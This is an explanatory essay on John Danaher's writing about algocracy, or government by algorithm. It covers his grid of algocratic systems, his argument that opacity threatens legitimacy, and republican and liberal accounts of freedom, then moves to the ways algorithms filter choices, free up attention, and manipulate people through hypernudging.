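# John Danaher's "Freedom in an Age of Algocracy" and republican freedom

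## What is algocracy, and why did Danaher first call it a threat?

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer programs to make, or help make, decisions that steer what people do. Tax authorities use such programs to pick returns for audit, lenders use them to score applicants, and navigation apps use them to route drivers. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about how this affects the people subject to it. In *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (in the *Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Technology*, ed. Shannon Vallor, Oxford University Press, 2020, pp. 250–272), John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, asks whether government by algorithm makes people less free. He argues that it can both free and enslave them.

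In *The Threat of Algocracy*, published four years before "Freedom in an Age of Algocracy", Danaher was worried about legitimacy rather than freedom. Legitimacy is the property a coercive public decision process must have to exercise authority over people rightfully. Much of the later chapter's vocabulary comes from that paper and a talk he gave the same year.

### Prices, rules and code

The sociologist A. Aneesh coined the word "algocracy" in the early 2000s while studying workers in India who worked online for companies in other countries. Aneesh distinguished three kinds of governance system by what steers people's behavior: prices in a market, rules and regulations in a bureaucracy, and computer code in an algocracy. For example, if an online form is coded to reject blank fields, no rule against leaving them blank is needed. The three systems overlap in practice, and a tax office can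 use both statutes and algorithms.

Danaher keeps this definition and adds to it. In the 2016 talk, published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he pointed to the suffix. Democracy is rule by the people and aristocracy is rule by aristocrats, so algocracy is rule by algorithm. He is interested in the authority that people and institutions hand over to code. By this broad definition, someone refused a loan by a credit-scoring program lives under an algocratic system, and so does a driver following a satnav. Danaher does not mean that machines have seized power, and he uses the word for good and bad systems alike.

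### A grid of 256 systems

Writers on automation commonly sort systems by whether a human is in the loop (the system needs human input to work), on the loop (a human can overrule it) or out of the loop altogether. Danaher found this too coarse, because people may keep one part of a job and leave another part to the machine. He borrowed a method from the philosopher Christian List, who maps a concept by identifying the dimensions along which it can vary, and split any decision process into four tasks. A revenue agency illustrates them:

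- sensing, or collecting data: the agency takes in tax returns;
- processing, or finding useful patterns in the data: it singles out the returns that look odd;
- acting: it carries out audits and imposes penalties;
- learning: it adjusts its methods for next year in the light of its mistakes.

Each task can be arranged in four ways: humans do it alone (1), share it with an algorithm (2), supervise an algorithm that does it (3), or leave it entirely to an algorithm (4). With four tasks, this gives 4^4 = 256 combinations within any one domain of decision-making. Danaher writes each combination as a string of numbers, in the order of the list above. The string 4-4-4-4 stands for a pure algocracy and 1-1-1-1 for no algocracy at all, so 255 of the combinations are kinds of algocracy. Also marking whether humans can interpret each step would double the options per task and bring the total to 8^4,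 or 4,096.

Albania has a real system, or at least a plan for one, that can be coded on this scale. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI bot called Diella as a member of his cabinet. According to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), the bot would manage and award all public tenders. Taken at face value, Diella would score a 4 for acting, and probably for sensing and processing too.

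The law and the later plans are more modest. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) found that Albania's procurement law, as amended in 2024, lets AI help with drafting requests for proposals, running digital auctions, freezing and unfreezing tenders after complaints, and monitoring contracts. The amendments don't specify which systems would do this or who would answer for their errors. Brojka's understanding in May 2026 was that the state's IT agency would buy a separate system for procurement, and that the announcement about Diella was political communication bordering on PR.

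Rama gave a fuller account on 17 November 2026, the date given in Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike*. He said the government was now ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. The official version, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, does give Diella a role, which is to draw each firm's records from more than 40 public registers. AI will also help analyse risk, draft documents and evaluate bids, while humans make the decisions. This scores roughly 4-2-1-1, though the last figure is a guess and all four describe a plan. Rama also said that Diella would supervise technical specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation. The grid has no number for an algorithm that supervises people, though it has one for the reverse.

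Danaher has doubts about the grid. Its numbered categories are less separate than they look, because there are many ways to "share" a task and "processing" covers very different kinds of work. He also noticed after building the grid that he had based it on a single concern, how far people take part in decisions and understand them. A system's code in the grid doesn't show whether its data are biased or its results harmful. He therefore offers the grid as one possible map of algocracy and expects people with other interests to draw others.

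### The argument of 2016

The concern with taking part and understanding comes from the legitimacy paper, which Danaher begins by separating two complaints. The first is hiddenness, where people's data is collected and used covertly, without their consent. This is a privacy issue, and the European Court of Justice acted on it in 2014 when it struck down a directive that made telecoms operators store customer data for up to two years. The second is opacity, where humans can't understand a system's reasons. An algorithm might still be opaque even if a government published every line of it and everyone whose data went into it had consented.

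Danaher argues that opacity endangers legitimacy. Some theorists judge a procedure's legitimacy by its results, others by how it treats the people involved. Danaher thinks both matter and that one sometimes has to give way to the other. Considering only results could justify cruelty to witnesses if it led to more accurate verdicts, while considering only treatment could justify a respectful procedure that plainly leads to bad decisions.

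The model for his argument is one that the political philosopher David Estlund constructed about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund set it out as a danger for anyone who cares mainly about results:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, against which people ought to judge the legitimacy of public decision-making.
2. In any society some people have better knowledge of those outcomes than others.
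3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore legitimacy is more likely where a knowledgeable elite decides.

Estlund rejects the conclusion. A procedure needs a justification that the people under it can understand and accept, and an elite's reasons may be beyond them, or beyond the elite's own power to articulate. Danaher then follows another philosopher, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in loosening the idea of an elite. Superior knowledge need not belong to a fixed class of clever people. It may extend to a few decisions only, or last a short time, or belong to a group and to none of its members. With that allowance an algorithm can fill the role. Officials favour it because it gets better answers, and Estlund's objection to the experts carries over:

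5. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
6. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
7. Therefore reliance on algocratic systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates premise 6 with an Amazon warehouse. Human storekeepers put books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software assigns each arriving item to whatever shelf has room, so workers need the software to plot a route when they fill an order. Everyone there knows the purpose is efficiency, but nobody could find an item unaided. Danaher fears that courts and ministries will also move from systems people can follow to ones they cannot.

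Danaher thinks it is not enough for citizens to know a system's purpose, as the warehouse workers do. A taxpayer, for example, could know that a program picks out likely evaders without knowing which factors trigger it. He argues that the state owes its citizens, as moral equals, a chance to scrutinise the factors behind decisions that bind them, if not every technical detail. He grants that designers could in principle build systems that allow this, but he sees three obstacles. Trade secrecy and official secrecy protect many programs. Machine-learning programs derive their own rules from data, and often their makers cannot tell why they produced a given output. New code is also built on old code, so a result may depend on the interaction of many programs written by many teams. These are good reasons to expect opacity, but they are general, and the paper's main example for premise 6, which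 is a forecast about public bodies, is a retailer's warehouse.

### Resisting and accommodating

One response would be to block or dismantle the systems, and the technology critic Evgeny Morozov has called for roughly this kind of sabotage. Danaher doubts that it could work, since the devices that gather the data are everywhere and increasingly hard to notice. His main objection is that it would give up the systems' benefits. Understaffed revenue agencies can use algorithms to find evasion that they would otherwise miss, and the money pays for public services. Smart grids make better use of renewable energy. In some fields, statistical methods already predict better than experts do. The systems may also make decisions fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automated profiling protects minorities from officials' implicit bias by limiting human discretion. Danaher does not endorse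 this argument, because programmers can write bias into code, but he thinks it is enough to show that resistance would sacrifice things people value in procedures as well as in results.

The remaining option is to keep the algorithms and find a way for people to stay involved, most obviously through human review. A European data protection directive then in force gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But a reviewer can do little with a process that no human can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, judges and citizens have to take the specialists' word, and the threat of algocracy becomes the threat of epistocracy again.

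In 2013, Danaher had proposed that drugs or implants to improve cognition might help to make public decisions legitimate. Here he argues against his own proposal. Modest enhancement would raise more people to the level of the ablest humans, which might deal with rule by experts, but it would not help with systems that even the ablest humans cannot follow. He deals more briefly with "sousveillance", the idea that citizens should turn cameras and recorders on the authorities. Recordings supply evidence of what officials did, but they do not explain how an algorithm works.

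His last candidate is partnership, in which each citizen has a personal AI assistant to make sense of the other algorithms. Danaher objects that individuals lack the large datasets that companies and governments hold, that they would depend on whoever designed the assistant, and that they might end up deferring to it. He illustrates the last point with chess, where top-ranked players could be poor partners for a computer because they were too inclined to second-guess it. The objection about datasets seems the weakest of the three, since an assistant needs only the record of a decision to explain it, not a large dataset of its own. The worry about deference is harder to answer. Danaher also considers building the algorithms into the human brain, but he calls this fanciful, and it might dissolve the individual agent whose participation it was meant to preserve.

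The most viable route Danaher can find is for the law to limit public bodies to systems that the ablest humans can understand, and for enhancement to bring everyone else up to that level. He is not hopeful that the enhancement technology will arrive in time, or that everyone would get it.

### Does opacity make government illegitimate?

Critics have concentrated on the step from opacity to illegitimacy, which rests on premise 5. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2022), Chomanski takes the premise to mean that without comprehension and informed participation, a government's decisions have no legitimacy at all. He proposes a weaker premise, that their absence is a prima facie reason to think legitimacy is diminished, which other reasons can outweigh. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants an opaque system has to justify it.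 Danaher could accept most of this, because he concludes only that there is a threat and his mixed view of legitimacy already allows for trade-offs.

Part of Chomanski's discussion of the weaker condition even strengthens Danaher's case. He imagines a city that must consult its residents before changing a law, and that holds the meeting, open to all, in a place reachable only by helicopter. The consultation is worth little to anyone who cannot pay for the flight. Similarly, if anybody could understand an algorithm after long and costly training, that is worth little to the people least able to afford the training, who may be the people its decisions affect most.

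Chomanski then turns to human decision-makers, imagining a Queen Oona who tries criminal cases. An ideal Oona weighs the evidence and gives her true reasons. A realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or when her polo team has unexpectedly lost. Matters improve if the realistic Oona has a sage whose advice makes her verdicts more accurate, even though the sage never explains herself. Chomanski next imagines that Oona, with experience, acquires a feel for cases that she cannot put into words and that makes her more accurate still. He thinks most of us would welcome this. If so, he argues, we should also welcome an Oona who reaches the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree, because Oona can explain her verdicts no better when she relies on her own intuition.

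Chomanski adds that real judges resemble the realistic queen. In one study of bail hearings that he cites, judges mentioned a complex set of considerations, but their decisions followed the prosecutors' recommendations. Since most voters know little about how their government makes decisions, they may have little to lose from algorithms. He ends by recommending that we look at whether algocracy improves social outcomes.

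The comparison with actual judges is fair, and it counts against anyone who thinks human decision-making is transparent, but it damages premise 5 less than it seems to. The public takes no part in Oona's court in any version of the story, so comparing the versions cannot show what participation is worth. A judge's stated reasons are also useful even when they are not what moved the judge, because the defendant can appeal against them and a higher court can find that they do not support the sentence. The philosopher Seth Lazar sets a similar requirement: people must be widely able to know about governing power and, if need be, challenge it, as MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises his view. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, also wants explanations that help the public scrutinise power, and argues that the usual kinds create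 new relationships of dependence. If challenge is what matters, most voters can remain ignorant of the details as long as somebody independent can find them out and object. This condition would be looser than Danaher's and easier to defend.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, challenges the link between opacity and illegitimacy. He argues that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. An example would be a claimant who loses a benefit and cannot contest the decision because nobody can give the reason for it. Volkov then argues that these obligations do not seem to bind an algorithmic decision-maker in the relevant sense. The standards we use to judge human rulers therefore apply to it with less force, and anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate has to find new grounds.

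Danaher could accommodate the first of these claims by counting participation and comprehension among the things to which the public has a right. The second depends on who rules. Most of the systems Danaher has in mind are mixed. A ministry or court adopts a program and issues the decisions in its own name, so the obligations stay with that ministry or court. If software ranks the bids for an Albanian road and an official signs the contract, the official owes the losing firm a reason. Volkov's argument is strongest against a pure 4-4-4-4 system, where no official is left at the point of decision, though even there some person or body chose to install the system.

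Danaher limited his 2016 argument to public decision-making because legitimacy, as he uses the term, is a requirement on coercive public authority. Yet his main illustration is a private warehouse, and many of the credit scores and route-finders he counts as algocratic belong to companies. Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, points out that people are increasingly unable to opt out of dealing with technology firms, which now intervene in the lives of whole populations. Danaher's 2016 argument does not cover the power of these firms.

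The 2016 argument also doesn't settle anything about freedom, because it concerns legitimacy, or the right to rule. A legitimate decision can still get in a person's way. For example, a tax audit can take up a taxpayer's week even if it follows a fair and intelligible procedure. An opaque route-finder, on the other hand, may take a driver to places she would never have found alone. To deal with such cases, Danaher needed an account of freedom. *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* argues that the existing debate had conceived of both freedom and algocracy too narrowly.

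## What does it take to be free?

The simplest account of freedom Danaher uses is freedom as non-interference, which philosophers associate with the liberal tradition and Isaiah Berlin. On this account, a person is free to do something if no relevant constraint actually stands in the way. Danaher explains two words in this definition in *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The definition says "relevant" because philosophers disagree about which constraints count. Humans can breathe only oxygen, but few people would call that a loss of freedom. It is harder to say whether a constraint counts when an office manager hints that washing the manager's car every weekend would help an employee's chances of promotion. The word "actually" limits the account to what happens, excluding what might have happened.

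By this measure, the week-long tax audit makes the taxpayer less free while it lasts, but a route-finder that only offers suggestions does not reduce its user's freedom. Neither does a power that somebody holds but never uses, and the critics start by objecting to this last conclusion.

### The kindly master

Critics of the view that freedom is the absence of interference are called republicans, after the Roman republic. Their main example is a slave whose master never interferes with him, perhaps because the master is kind or because the slave has learned to please him. The slave would be free on that view, even though slavery is one of the clearest cases of unfreedom.

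Philip Pettit, the best-known of today's republicans, builds on Berlin's image of open doors in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. Berlin held that a person is free in a choice only if every door is open, including the doors she doesn't want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door at will. A slave whose master leaves every door open is therefore still unfree, because the master could shut them.

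Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, is in a similar position, because law and custom give her husband Torvald power over her. Even if Torvald wishes her nothing but good and regrets having that power, she can do as she likes only while his goodwill lasts. Pettit, who discusses the couple in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), thinks the remedy has to come from the law, since a kinder Torvald would have just as much power.

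Freedom as non-domination is therefore the robust absence of arbitrary interference. The absence is robust if it holds across a range of possible circumstances, including one in which the master is in a bad mood. Pettit calls a power arbitrary when its holder can use it more or less at will because nothing checks it. Domination comes in degrees, and its degree depends partly on how much trouble or danger the holder would face in using the power.

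Pettit asks for protection only in the basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and changing jobs, and enough of it that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Laws on marriage, employment and companies can protect people from private domination by a spouse, an employer or a firm. But a state strong enough to enforce these laws could itself dominate everyone, which is public domination. Pettit relies on elections, independent courts and the right to contest decisions to guard against this, in a system that citizens control on equal terms. If a prison goes up near someone's house, she should have reason to blame tough luck rather than the ill will of officials.

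Liberals think they can explain the slave's case without the republican view of freedom. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) argue in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* that liberals can also count possible interference, weighted by how probable it would be if the person tried to act. A slave who has to flatter his master cannot both speak his mind and keep his other options, so he has less freedom than he seems to. A kind master's mood may also change. The two sides then disagree only about a master who is almost certain never to interfere. Republicans say his slave is still unfree. Liberals reply that such a master is unrealistic, and that if he did exist, his slave would have nothing to fear. The republicans seem to be right here, because owning a person needs a justification however small the chance of interference, and hardly anyone would call a slave free.

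### Four accounts in a table

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, noticed that non-interference and non-domination differ in two respects at once. One is whether the absence of constraint has to be robust. The other is whether the account is moralised, meaning that a constraint takes away freedom only if it is morally unjustified. Christian List, whose method of mapping concepts Danaher borrowed for his grid of algocracies, and Laura Valentini put the two questions together and got four accounts:

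| | Any relevant constraint counts | Only arbitrary constraints count |
|---|---|---|
| Actual absence is enough | Non-interference (Berlin) | Moralised non-interference (Robert Nozick, Ronald Dworkin) |
| Absence must be robust | Freedom as independence | Non-domination (Pettit) |

List and Valentini argue that the best of the four accounts is the one in the lower left, freedom as independence, which almost nobody had defended. It defines freedom as the robust absence of relevant constraints, justified or not. They test each account by whether it picks out the constraints that need justification and whether it fits the ordinary use of the word "freedom". They reject the top row because both accounts there count the happy slave as free. They reject the right-hand column because the accounts there count a justly imprisoned burglar as free, although locking him up needs a justification, even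 if a good one is available, and people would ordinarily say he is not free.

Pettit denies that his account of freedom is moralised, and says that "arbitrary" is a descriptive word. As Danaher's post presents his view, interference is arbitrary when it goes against the interests a person avows. On this definition, a government that taxes a citizen who avows an interest in paying no tax dominates her, even if the tax is legitimate. List and Valentini object that almost every democratic decision goes against what some citizen avows. Pettit must either accept that democracies constantly dominate their citizens or say that only morally acceptable interests count, which would moralise his account.

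In 2026 Pettit emphasises whether power is checked. He separates an arbitrary power of interference, meaning an unchecked one, from a power of arbitrary interference, which does sound like a moral criticism. The reluctant taxpayer's freedom then depends on whether she has an equal share in an adequate system for controlling the state, whatever she thinks of the tax. This is a better answer than the one about avowed interests, though it is hard to say what makes a share equal or a system adequate without some moral judgement. Pettit can also address the burglar's case. He allows that a prisoner loses many choices, but thinks the prisoner may keep the status of a free person if he has the same legal protections as everyone else.

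Freedom as independence has a worse problem. Carter and Shnayderman show this by rewriting a passage from List and Valentini, replacing the slave and master with a man called Mark and his wife, who could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. She almost certainly won't, but List and Valentini say that low probability makes no difference. Pettit could reply that her power is not arbitrary, because she would not get away with it. List and Valentini cannot give this reply, because they count all constraints, arbitrary or not. They allow robustness to come in degrees, but Mark's safety depends on his wife's decision just as the slave's depends on his master's. If the slave is unfree, so is Mark, and so is anyone who crosses a road in front of a driver.

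### Kolodny's challenge

Carter and Shnayderman think a milder version of this problem affects Pettit too, since somebody might always take over the state. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, goes much further. He agrees that the slave and Nora have a serious complaint but thinks republicans have misidentified it. In *The Pecking Order*, a short piece on his 2023 book of the same name, Kolodny (2024) explains that much political feeling that looks like a concern for individual freedom is really unease about inequality between persons. On his view, the slave's complaint is that he has a superior. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) calls domination an "unstable amalgam" of this concern about inequality and a concern about protection from invasion.

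His main argument is that nobody could ever escape domination as republicans define it. They hold that any will can dominate, whether it belongs to a person, a company or a state, and that the ability to interfere is enough. If all your neighbours decided together to interfere with you, they would succeed, so they seem to dominate you now, however friendly they are. A state could restrain them, but it can dominate you too, and it is stronger. The citizens together might be able to restrain the state, but then nothing would restrain them.

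Kolodny's own ideal requires less. People have a claim against standing below another individual in a hierarchy, and the claim weakens if the difference in power is brief, narrow in scope or easy to escape. Officials can have power over citizens without being their superiors if, for instance, they answer to the citizens and everyone has equal influence over what they do. The ideal also covers cases where nobody interferes. Kolodny imagines a society whose drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to black ones. Refusing a lift does not seem to interfere with anyone's choice, but it leaves black people with less power than white people.

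In Kolodny's version of the example, the man with the dirty car is a boss who tells an employee to wash it or be fired. Kolodny argues that the boss does not interfere, because the employee loses nothing he is entitled to, and so republicans cannot explain what is wrong. In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi (2025) answers that this is an ordinary threat, since the employee can no longer keep the job without washing the car. Icardi concedes that a miserable job offer to someone out of work is a harder case for Pettit, because it adds an option. For this case, Icardi turns to the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who counts power as domination only when it rests on a lasting social inequality. Kolodny replies that this makes Gädeke's theory a theory of hierarchy, which is what he was recommending.

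Pettit replies to the main argument by distinguishing powers that an agent already has from powers that an agent might come to have. An employer already has the power to fire a worker who speaks out. Your neighbours might band together, but no agent yet has the power they would have as a group, so there is only a risk, to be taken as seriously as it is probable. A crowd can become a dominating agent without any formal organisation. Pettit imagines a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a customer if each of them knows that the others would back him up in throwing the customer out. He argues that citizens who keep a check on their government are different. They resemble drivers, who avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road but have no comparable plan for attacking cyclists.

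Pettit also objects to Kolodny's ideal. He reads Kolodny as saying that a more powerful person subordinates a weaker one only if the more powerful person uses or welcomes that power, or the weaker one submits to it. Torvald could then end Nora's subordination by being thoroughly well disposed toward her, and Nora could end it by defying him. If she didn't defy him, she would be partly to blame for her subordination, which few people who object to her situation would want to say.

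The distinction between the two kinds of possibility resolves the case of the neighbours. It does not help with Mark, because his wife is an actual person who could attack him with a knife, so Pettit has to rely on the law that would punish her. His answer about the citizens is also less secure than he suggests. If most voters dislike a minority, and each knows that the others do, they are rather like the customers in the café, and an election gives them a way to act together. Courts and a constitution may still stop them, but then the minority's freedom depends on how well those institutions can resist the majority.

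Pettit's account has one practical advantage for a theory of algocracy, which is that it counts companies and states among the agents that can dominate people. Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be anyone's superior, so on his view a credit-scoring company could not subordinate its customers, though the people who run it might.

### Autonomy

Someone whom nobody dominates may still have little say in how her life goes, because she has too few options or cannot carry out her plans. Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, covers such cases with the idea of autonomy, or being the author of one's own life. He takes three conditions for it from the philosopher Joseph Raz:

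- rationality: the person can form fairly complex intentions and work out how to achieve them;
- adequate options: there is a decent range of things to choose from;
- independence: other people do not coerce or manipulate the choice.

Danaher widens the third condition to include freedom from both interference and domination, so the dispute between Berlin's followers and Pettit's falls under that one condition. He also suggests reading the conditions as matters of degree, rather than as thresholds that make a choice autonomous once it has enough of each. On his reading, more of each makes a person more autonomous, but the returns eventually diminish and may even turn negative, as when somebody faces so many options that she cannot decide.

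The conditions of autonomy can also conflict, and people may have to give up some independence to be more autonomous overall. Danaher's political example is Hobbes's argument that people need a coercive state to protect them from coercion by one another. His personal example is an app that blocked distracting apps while he was trying to finish the paper.

Suppose a writer sets such an app to block the news until noon. When she tries to read the news at ten, the app stops her, which looks like interference, although she arranged it herself. She loses an option for the morning but can carry out her plan to write, and she is less subject to her own weak will, which Danaher counts as an internal threat to independence. He judges that an app used like this promotes autonomy. Now suppose the company behind it could change what it blocks without asking her. The company would then be a doorkeeper,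 with power over her options even if it never touched the settings. Looking only at interference would miss this power, while looking only at domination would miss what she gained from the app.

Danaher therefore has reason to draw on several accounts of freedom. The keywords of *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* include non-interference, non-domination and autonomy, along with coercion and manipulation. They do not include freedom as independence, although four years earlier he had called it arguably more plausible than its rivals. The abstract does not rank the accounts. In a 2017 post for the IEET, Danaher had discussed Hoye and Monaghan's argument that non-domination explains the effects of algocracy better than liberal accounts do, but also needs modifying. In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) take a similar position to Danaher's, treating non-domination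 and an adequate degree of autonomy as separate requirements of freedom.

The drawback of this breadth is that the accounts can lead to different conclusions about a single system, as they do for the writer's app, and Danaher offers no formula for combining them. He accepts this, and concludes in the chapter that people will have to judge the systems case by case because both freedom and algocracy are so complex.

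## How can algorithms make people more free, and how less?

Danaher advises judging systems case by case. To guide those judgments, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* identifies five mechanisms, which he considers relatively novel, through which algorithms affect freedom. Two can make people freer. Choice filtration cuts a large set of options down to a manageable number, and cognitive slack is the mental capacity people gain when they hand some decisions to an algorithm. The other three can make people less free. Algorithms can threaten the rationality of decisions, manipulate choices, and subject people to micro-domination, which is many small instances of domination that add up.

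Danaher also warns against judging these mechanisms in isolation. Managers, officials and advertisers limited people's freedom long before anyone automated their work, so the fair comparison is between a system and whatever it replaces. Someone who objects to a program that screens job applications, for instance, should ask how hiring managers used to treat applicants.

### Choice filtration

Danaher gives the example of a film service that offers ten million titles in random order. A viewer might be unable to choose, like Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical story that cannot decide between two equally good piles of hay. A recommender that shows her twenty films she may like removes most of the options from her screen, but it makes her better able to choose.

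This argument draws on what the psychologist Barry Schwartz calls the paradox of choice. The best-known evidence for it is an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 6 jams or 24. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one.

Later work suggests the effect is much less general. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large sets 34. The mean effect of a larger set was virtually zero, although results varied considerably between studies. Scheibehenne had also tried to repeat the jam experiment in a German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display.

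*Choice overload* (Chernev and colleagues, 2015) explained some of the variation. Too much choice is more likely to cause trouble when the decision is difficult, the options are complex, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort. The overall effect was significant once the analysis accounted for these factors. Having too few options may be the more common problem, though. Wikiversity's *Overchoice and motivation* (2023) reports a finding by Reutskaja and colleagues that feeling one has too little choice predicts dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling one has too much.

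Danaher acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, but his argument doesn't depend on most of it, because nobody has time to look through ten million films, whether or not trying would make them miserable. The experiments are more useful for showing who needs a filter. As Scheibehenne and colleagues point out, people who already have clear preferences tend to do better with more options. They need a search tool that follows their instructions, which the legal scholar Michal Gal calls a "stated preference" algorithm. She contrasts this with a "predicted preference" algorithm, which predicts what the user wants from data about her and others. Danaher thinks the first kind obviously enhances autonomy and the second does so much less.

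People who don't know what they want therefore gain most from a predictive filter, but they are also the least likely to notice when it serves its owner instead of them. Danaher worries that a company may choose the range of options to suit its own interests. Google Maps goes further than a short list by highlighting one route, which may be the only one a driver seriously considers. A tool that acts by default goes further still and makes the choice itself unless somebody stops it. The complexity scientist David Krakauer compares users of recommenders to Homer's lotus eaters, who enjoyed the fruit so much that they stopped caring about going home. That seems too strong for a film menu whose user can switch off the recommendations and search the whole catalogue, but it better describes a service without that switch.

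### Cognitive slack

In 1911 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances by extending the number of things people can do without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army has to save for decisive moments. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), Danaher turns this into an argument for outsourcing. The more mental effort people use on trivial matters, the less they have for important ones. AI assistants reduce the effort that trivial matters take, so it would be good to hand more of these matters over to them.

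The word "slack" comes from Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who study how scarcity affects thinking. They argue that people who are short of money focus on money matters and have less attention left for everything else. *Cognitive Scarcity and Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Danaher, 2018) describes one of Mullainathan and Shafir's studies, which took place in a New Jersey shopping mall. Participants read a story that made them think about raising either $150 or $1,500, then took tests of problem-solving and self-control. Richer participants did equally well in both cases, but poorer ones did significantly worse after thinking about the larger sum, by as much as 13 or 14 IQ points in problem-solving. Brundage and Danaher argue that widely available AI assistants could relieve some of this burden and so reduce one kind of inequality.

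The study supports the first half of that argument, that money worries use up attention, but it does not show that an assistant would free up that attention. An app that reminds someone of an unpaid bill leaves the bill unpaid, and may make them worry about it more often.

The technology writer Nicholas Carr thinks that relying on assistants could leave people with less mental capacity. He cites experiments by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues, who asked people to solve a puzzle about getting missionaries safely across a river with cannibals. Some used software that showed which moves the rules allowed, and others had no help. The people with help were faster at first. Later, those without help solved the puzzle more efficiently and made fewer wrong moves, and after eight months they remembered the solution better. George Mason University's *AI and the Rise of Cognitive Overload* (2026)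 raises a similar concern about a gradual decline in the mental resources that deep thought requires.

Danaher accepts that people lose skills they stop using, but he asks whether the lost skill matters. For example, his bank's software sorts his spending and suggests savings. He no longer keeps track in his head, and he saves more money than before. To make a general case against assistants, Carr would have to show either that the loss spreads well beyond the task or that it affects an ability people value for its own sake. Danaher therefore proposes that people should probably avoid AI assistance where the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread and the practical benefit is slight.

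The assistants Danaher discussed in 2018 mostly made suggestions, whereas the personal agents of 2026 can shop and send email by themselves. These agents fit Gabriel and colleagues' definition of an assistant, which appears in MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), because they plan and carry out sequences of actions for their users. A parent who hands the weekly shopping to an agent gains slack, because she gets back the time and attention it took. But the agent also picks the brands, and perhaps the shop, and she never sees the options it rejects.

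It is also not always obvious which decisions are minor. The philosopher Evan Selinger argues that some messages are valuable because the sender was thinking of the recipient while writing them. Nobody loses anything when an agent moves a dentist's appointment, but a bereaved friend who receives a message written by an agent doesn't get the sender's attention. Danaher takes this objection more seriously than Carr's, but he doubts that it applies to the many tasks that people value only for their results.

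### Threats to rationality

Danaher has not always given this mechanism the same weight. In 2018 he wrote that AI assistants might threaten rationality, depending on how much a person has to understand about her own choices. Machine-learning systems are often opaque, so someone who follows a single recommendation without question may be acting without a rationale she can understand. Danaher did not think this was usually serious, because she can still understand why she defers to the system. A driver may not know why the satnav suggests a back road, but she knows that its directions have usually been right. The problem becomes serious when she defers so automatically that she no longer decides to do it.

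In his 2019 paper on outsourcing, Danaher was inclined to discount the effect. He argued that digital assistants are useful only to people who already have complex goals, so the tools work with their users' rationality. He mentioned Carr's view, as well as Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger's fear that such tools may train people to react like simple machines, but he expected the important effects to be on people's options and independence. Yet *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, published the next year, includes threats to rationality among its five mechanisms.

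This looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind. The 2019 paper is about tools that people mostly adopt for themselves, such as fitness apps, while the chapter is about algocracy in general. But Danaher also had good reason for the change. In 2019 he doubted that the tools could "completely undermine" anyone's capacity to plan. On his own reading of Raz, however, autonomy comes in degrees, so a tool that made someone a slightly worse planner would also make her slightly less autonomous. The river-crossing experiment is modest evidence of such a loss. Rubel and colleagues point to another danger. Algorithmic systems can exploit weaknesses in human agency, and this could happen even to people whose ability to plan is intact.

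### Hypernudging

The fourth mechanism, manipulation, has an algorithmic form that the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudging. She starts from two ways of regulating behaviour. A government that wants to stop drink-driving can set a legal limit and punish people who exceed it, or it can require every car to have a breathalyser that stops the engine from starting if the driver is over the limit. Yeung calls the second method design-based regulation and counts nudges as a mild version of it (Danaher 2017, *Algocracy as Hypernudging*).

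A nudge arranges people's options so that a quirk of human psychology makes them more likely to choose one, without removing the others. People tend to stick with the default, so a pension scheme that enrols them unless they opt out gets more of them to save. This nudge is the same for every employee and changes slowly, if at all. A hypernudge relies on patterns in data that no human could spot, adapts to one person and keeps changing as she responds. Suppose a shopping app detects that a customer ignores discounts in the morning but buys late at night when she sees a message that stock is low. The app can send her that message at 11 p.m. and switch to something else if she stops responding.

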